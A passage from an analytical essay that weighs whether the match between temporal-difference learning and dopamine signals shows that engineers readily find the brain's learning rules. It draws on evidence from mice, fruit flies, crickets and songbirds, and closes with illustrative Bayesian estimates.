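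Cao and Yamins call their principle a tautology, since more constraints must leave fewer systems that satisfy them. If a task has only one good solution, or if many lineages reach similar ones, a machine that does the task should resemble the brain. But they note that a task may also have several good solutions, and that evolution may have happened on one and kept it. A feature can then be common among animals because they inherited it, even if something else would have worked.

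Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the principle into mathematics. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units a network layer must use to do it. Suppose a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can do the task well enough with fewer than 80. Suppose also that a linear formula converts one network's activity into another's, both at this layer and at the next. Then, under the conditions of their theorem, at least 80 of the 100 units must each have a counterpart in the other network that responds in the same way apart from scale. Another theorem shows that if two minimal networks agree in the looser, linear sense at their last layer, they must also agree at every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergent evolution between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

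Their theorems don't settle the question about learning rules. They compare what the units respond to in finished networks of minimal size and similar design, and the proof doesn't depend on how the networks came to be that way. Cao and Yamins treat the learning rule as separate from a network's architecture and its goal. Two systems could therefore learn by quite different rules and still represent the world alike. If so, a hard task would force engineers towards representations like the brain's, but leave them free to train their networks by methods that no brain uses.

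### What DeepMind concluded from the match

DeepMind's researchers drew a different lesson. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, a post about their study of distributional reinforcement learning in mice, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) write that the finding gives them "increased confidence that AI research is on the right track", because the brain, the most intelligent entity they know of, already uses the algorithm.

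The match is evidence that the learning rule is useful, not that engineers can reach it easily. If a brain uses a method, the method can be part of a system with wide abilities, and it is less likely to be a trick that only works in video games. That conclusion is sensible but modest, because brains also use calcium and sleep, and a method can be part of such a system without being what makes it intelligent. The neurons in question came from mice, and Shulman and Bostrom warn about a similar inference. They say an animal's clever behaviour may depend on algorithms that are hard to build upon, just as chess programs beat people at chess but do not adapt easily to anything else.

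The inference is also only as strong as the evidence that mouse dopamine neurons do what the algorithm does, and that evidence rests largely on one correlation in a few dozen cells. If a match should raise our confidence in AI research, then our confidence should fall when researchers look for a method in the brain and don't find it, but companies seldom publish posts about such negative results.

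### The mechanisms that nobody counts

DeepMind's researchers started with an algorithm and looked for it in the brain. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it can't reveal a learning rule that engineers don't already have.

Suppose the brain has 20 learning mechanisms and engineers know five of them, along with many methods that no brain uses. Researchers who compare engineers' methods with brain recordings will eventually report five matches. They won't report the other 15 mechanisms, because nobody has equations that describe them. A reader of the literature would see that engineers had already reached all five known brain rules and conclude that engineers can reach every rule the brain uses, when they had reached only a quarter of them.

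Research on insects shows how strongly a known rule can shape what people look for. Insects learn which smells lead to food or danger in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. A smell activates a small set of cells there, called Kenyon cells, which connect to a few output neurons that steer the insect towards or away from the smell. Learning changes the strength of those connections. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, reviewed 25 years of computer models of this circuit and sorted their learning rules into four broad types:

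| Type of rule | When a connection from a Kenyon cell to an output neuron changes |
|---|---|
| Hebbian | When both cells are active together |
| Kandelian | When dopamine arrives while the Kenyon cell is active, whatever the output neuron is doing |
| Three-factor | When both cells are active and a reinforcing signal such as dopamine arrives |
| Prediction error | As in the Kandelian rule, except that the output neurons reduce the dopamine signal as their prediction improves |

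The earliest model in Webb's survey used a form of prediction error called "predictive Hebbian learning", which is also the title of the 1995 paper by Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague. It was based on a single honeybee neuron that responds strongly to sugar and, after training, to a smell that predicts sugar. Earlier authors had suggested that the mushroom body might reduce this neuron's response to sugar once the bee expected it. Webb found that this reduction was apparently a hypothesis that no one had tested quantitatively.

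The next generation of modellers dropped prediction errors and treated the mushroom body as a device for classifying smells. Others built on evidence that insects can form memories without activity in the output neurons. Modellers returned to prediction error in recent years, after anatomists mapped connections from the output neurons back to the dopamine neurons. Webb finds this return understandable because it gives the insect circuit a strong theoretical foundation, but warns that looking at the circuit through existing theory "might distort our perspective".

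She describes two models whose designers did not start from prediction errors. One group built a circuit of six dopamine neurons and six output neurons, using connections that experimenters had found in fruit flies. It learned quickly and moved what it had learned into long-term memory, though it had none of the direct negative feedback that a prediction error requires. The other group, in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (2021), trained a network with 20 dopamine neurons to do what flies do in learning experiments. As a population, these neurons behaved as if they signalled a prediction error, but individual neurons varied a great deal, and that variety seemed to matter to the network's performance. When the group trained the network to detect new smells instead, its dopamine neurons behaved differently.

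A researcher who looked in that network only for a prediction error would have found one and stopped looking. To the extent that real brains are like this network, the matches reported in the literature are real but leave out an unknown amount of what the same neurons do.

A learning rule is also a small part of a learner. In Cao and Yamins's terms, the TD rule supplies part of one of three ingredients, and engineers had to find the rest by other means. One missing part is the reward. Young zebra finches memorise an adult male's song and then practise alone until they can copy it, with no food or other external reward. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) argues that the bird must somehow construct an internal measure of how good each attempt is. A TD learner can use such a measure, but the TD rule does not create it.

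### Flies, crickets and songbirds

If distantly related animals had each evolved learning from prediction errors separately, this would suggest that it is a natural solution, which evolution reaches repeatedly, as engineers have. If they inherited it from a common ancestor, their shared ability counts as only one discovery.

Shulman and Bostrom rely on separate origins in the same way. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever human intelligence needs, but not that anything similar evolved outside our line. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed tool use and memory, as crows and elephants did on other branches. So getting from a simple nervous system to that level of ability probably isn't extremely hard.

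Fruit flies provide some of the best evidence for reward expectations in insects. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) let single flies choose repeatedly between two smells in a Y-shaped chamber. The reward was a flash of red light that activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, so it tasted sugar without filling up. Each smell had its own chance of producing a reward on each trial, and an available reward stayed until the fly collected it. The chances changed after every 80 choices.

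The 18 flies roughly followed the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated in 1961. Under this law, animals divide their choices among options in proportion to the rewards they have received from each. Suppose a fly chooses smell A 60 times and gets 30 rewards, and chooses smell B 20 times and gets 10. It chose A three times as often as B and got three times as many rewards from it, so its choices follow the law. Each smell also yielded 0.5 rewards per choice.

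A learner that compares each reward with the average of its recent rewards would settle at this point. Both smells yield 0.5 rewards per choice, the same as its average, so its errors average zero and its preference stops changing. Now suppose the fly had chosen each smell 40 times and received 28 rewards from A and 12 from B. A would have yielded 0.7 rewards per choice and B 0.3, against an average of 0.5. The errors would average +0.2 after choosing A and −0.2 after choosing B, so the fly would start to favour A. As it chose A more often, it would find fewer rewards waiting there per visit and more waiting at B, until the two yielded the same again.

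Rajagopalan and colleagues also considered a simpler strategy, in which a fly stays with a smell after a reward and switches after going unrewarded. The flies did not follow this pattern, and they took 15 to 20 choices to adjust after the chances of reward changed, so they were evidently using more than their last experience. In a simpler version of the task, flies that lacked a particular dopamine receptor in their Kenyon cells showed no detectable learning. The researchers propose a rule that uses expected reward to change connections between neurons. This rule could explain the matching, but fitting the behaviour does not show what the dopamine neurons signal.

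Blocking has been a less reliable sign of prediction-error learning in insects. According to Webb, one group reported blocking in bees, but the effect did not clearly reappear under careful controls, and similar experiments with smells in flies found none. She points out that an insect might perceive two smells together as a new smell. The reward would then be a surprise, and the insect would learn even if it relied on prediction errors. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, reached the same conclusion with a model of the fly's mushroom body, in which learning depended on prediction errors but blocking could still be absent. This is a fair point, but blocking is a lenient test if finding it supports the theory and not finding it doesn't count against the theory.

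The results from crickets are cleaner. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, found blocking in crickets and looked for a test that could separate prediction errors from other explanations of it. One rival explanation is that animals stop paying attention to a cue that adds no information. Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez (2018), in *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect*, report that blocking appears after a single trial with the two cues together. An animal can hardly have learned to ignore the new cue before meeting it, so this result counts against the attention explanation.

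The decisive test used a drug that blocks octopamine, a chemical messenger. In Terao and colleagues' model, octopamine carries the reward error to the connections that produce the cricket's response, while separate connections form the prediction without it. A cricket trained under the drug should therefore learn to predict the reward but not to respond to the cue. When it is later trained with the same cue and no drug, the prediction should cancel the error, and the cricket should still fail to learn the response. If the drug had simply prevented all learning, the second training should work. The crickets failed to learn in the second training, an effect called auto-blocking.

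*Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (2017) reports blocking and auto-blocking in crickets learning about punishment, with dopamine as the messenger. Much of this work comes from one group at Hokkaido University, so it would be more convincing if other groups replicated it.

None of these insect results is specific to TD learning, since simpler error-correcting rules also explain matching and blocking. To show that insects have the part Sutton and Barto added, researchers would need to test how insects learn one prediction from another.

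In songbirds, dopamine seems to carry errors about singing. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) describes recordings from dopamine neurons in the VTA. Fewer than 15 per cent of these neurons send fibres to the song circuit, but those were the ones that signalled singing errors. Most of the neurons that project to other parts of the movement system carried no information about song. The signal also seems to matter for learning. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025) reports that young zebra finches copy their tutor's song poorly if experimenters deplete the dopamine in Area X, the part of the song circuit that receives these fibres.

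Birds almost certainly inherited this system from an ancestor they share with mammals. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (2014) describes the songbird's Area X as the counterpart of the mammalian basal ganglia, and its dopamine comes from the same two midbrain regions as ours. Shulman and Bostrom put the last common ancestor of crows and humans at about 300 million years ago. Songbirds therefore don't count as a second origin, but they do show that evolution could apply an existing error signal to a new kind of outcome, the quality of a song.

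Insects are harder to judge. *Presynaptic inhibition of dopamine neurons controls optimistic bias*, a 2021 study of fruit flies, notes that dopamine neurons deal mainly with reward across the major groups of animals, which suggests inheritance from a very old ancestor. But the details differ even among insects. In fruit flies some dopamine neurons respond to sugar, whereas in crickets, according to *Roles of Octopamine and Dopamine Neurons for Mediating Appetitive and Aversive Signals* (2017), octopamine signals reward and dopamine signals punishment. The circuits also differ between flies and mice. In fly models, feedback from the output neurons reduces the dopamine signal, while in mice a prediction in the striatum first excites the dopamine neurons and then inhibits them.

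Shulman and Bostrom note that eyes with very different structures evolved in many lineages, yet all use opsin proteins and some shared regulatory genes that were already present in a common ancestor. Learning from prediction errors may have a similar history, in which lineages inherited the chemistry but evolved the circuits separately. The evidence so far also fits inheritance of both, with later changes.

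Even if insects clearly evolved the rule separately, that would not settle how easy it is to reach. In slides on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Carl Shulman raises the possibility that the common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend. If our existence depended on that luck, everything the ancestor's descendants evolved would look easy, because they all started from the same design. Engineers start without neurons, so they can't count on the same advantage.

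### Putting numbers on the match

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far the match should move someone's opinion. Suppose we start at even odds between two claims. On one, brain learning rules are easy for engineers to find. On the other, they are hard. If they are easy, a match like the one between TD learning and dopamine has a probability of 0.9. If they are hard, it has a probability of 0.1. After seeing the match, the probability that the rules are easy is

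0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

A single match would then take us from 50 to 90 per cent. These figures are only for illustration, as are those that follow.

A 0.1 probability of a match if most brain rules were hard to reach may be too low. Engineers borrowed from psychology, theorists were looking for a match, and TD models are flexible, so a match might well turn up anyway. If we raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the calculation becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6. The match then raises the probability that the rules are easy to reach only from 50 to 60 per cent.

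| Probability of a match if the rules are hard | Belief that they are easy, after one match |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 0.3 | 75 per cent |
| 0.6 | 60 per cent |
| 0.9 | 50 per cent |

In the last row, the match is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence for either answer. A reader who thinks 0.6 is too high can use the row for 0.3, but using the first row requires a good deal of confidence that the two discoveries were independent.

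The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who started at only a 20 per cent chance that the rules are easy to reach would move to 69 per cent with the first pair of figures, and to 27 per cent with the pair 0.9 and 0.6.

More matches would strengthen the case if they were independent. A second independent match with the same probabilities would raise the estimate from 60 per cent to 69 per cent. The distributional version of TD learning is not really independent, because DeepMind's researchers derived it from the first rule and tested it in the same kind of neuron. Other rules proposed for dopamine also have similar counterparts in engineering, which deserve some weight, but neuroscientists took several of those rules from engineers.

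A miss would change our belief much more than a match does. Suppose neuroscientists worked out one of the brain's learning rules from recordings alone, and engineers had never thought of it. With the figures above, the chance of this is 0.1 if the rules are easy to reach and 0.4 if they are hard. One such case after one match would lower our belief that they are easy from 60 per cent to 27 per cent, and it would take four matches to outweigh it. Finding out what one of the 15 uncounted mechanisms in the earlier example does would therefore teach us more about how readily engineers reach the brain's rules than another confirmation that dopamine resembles a TD error.
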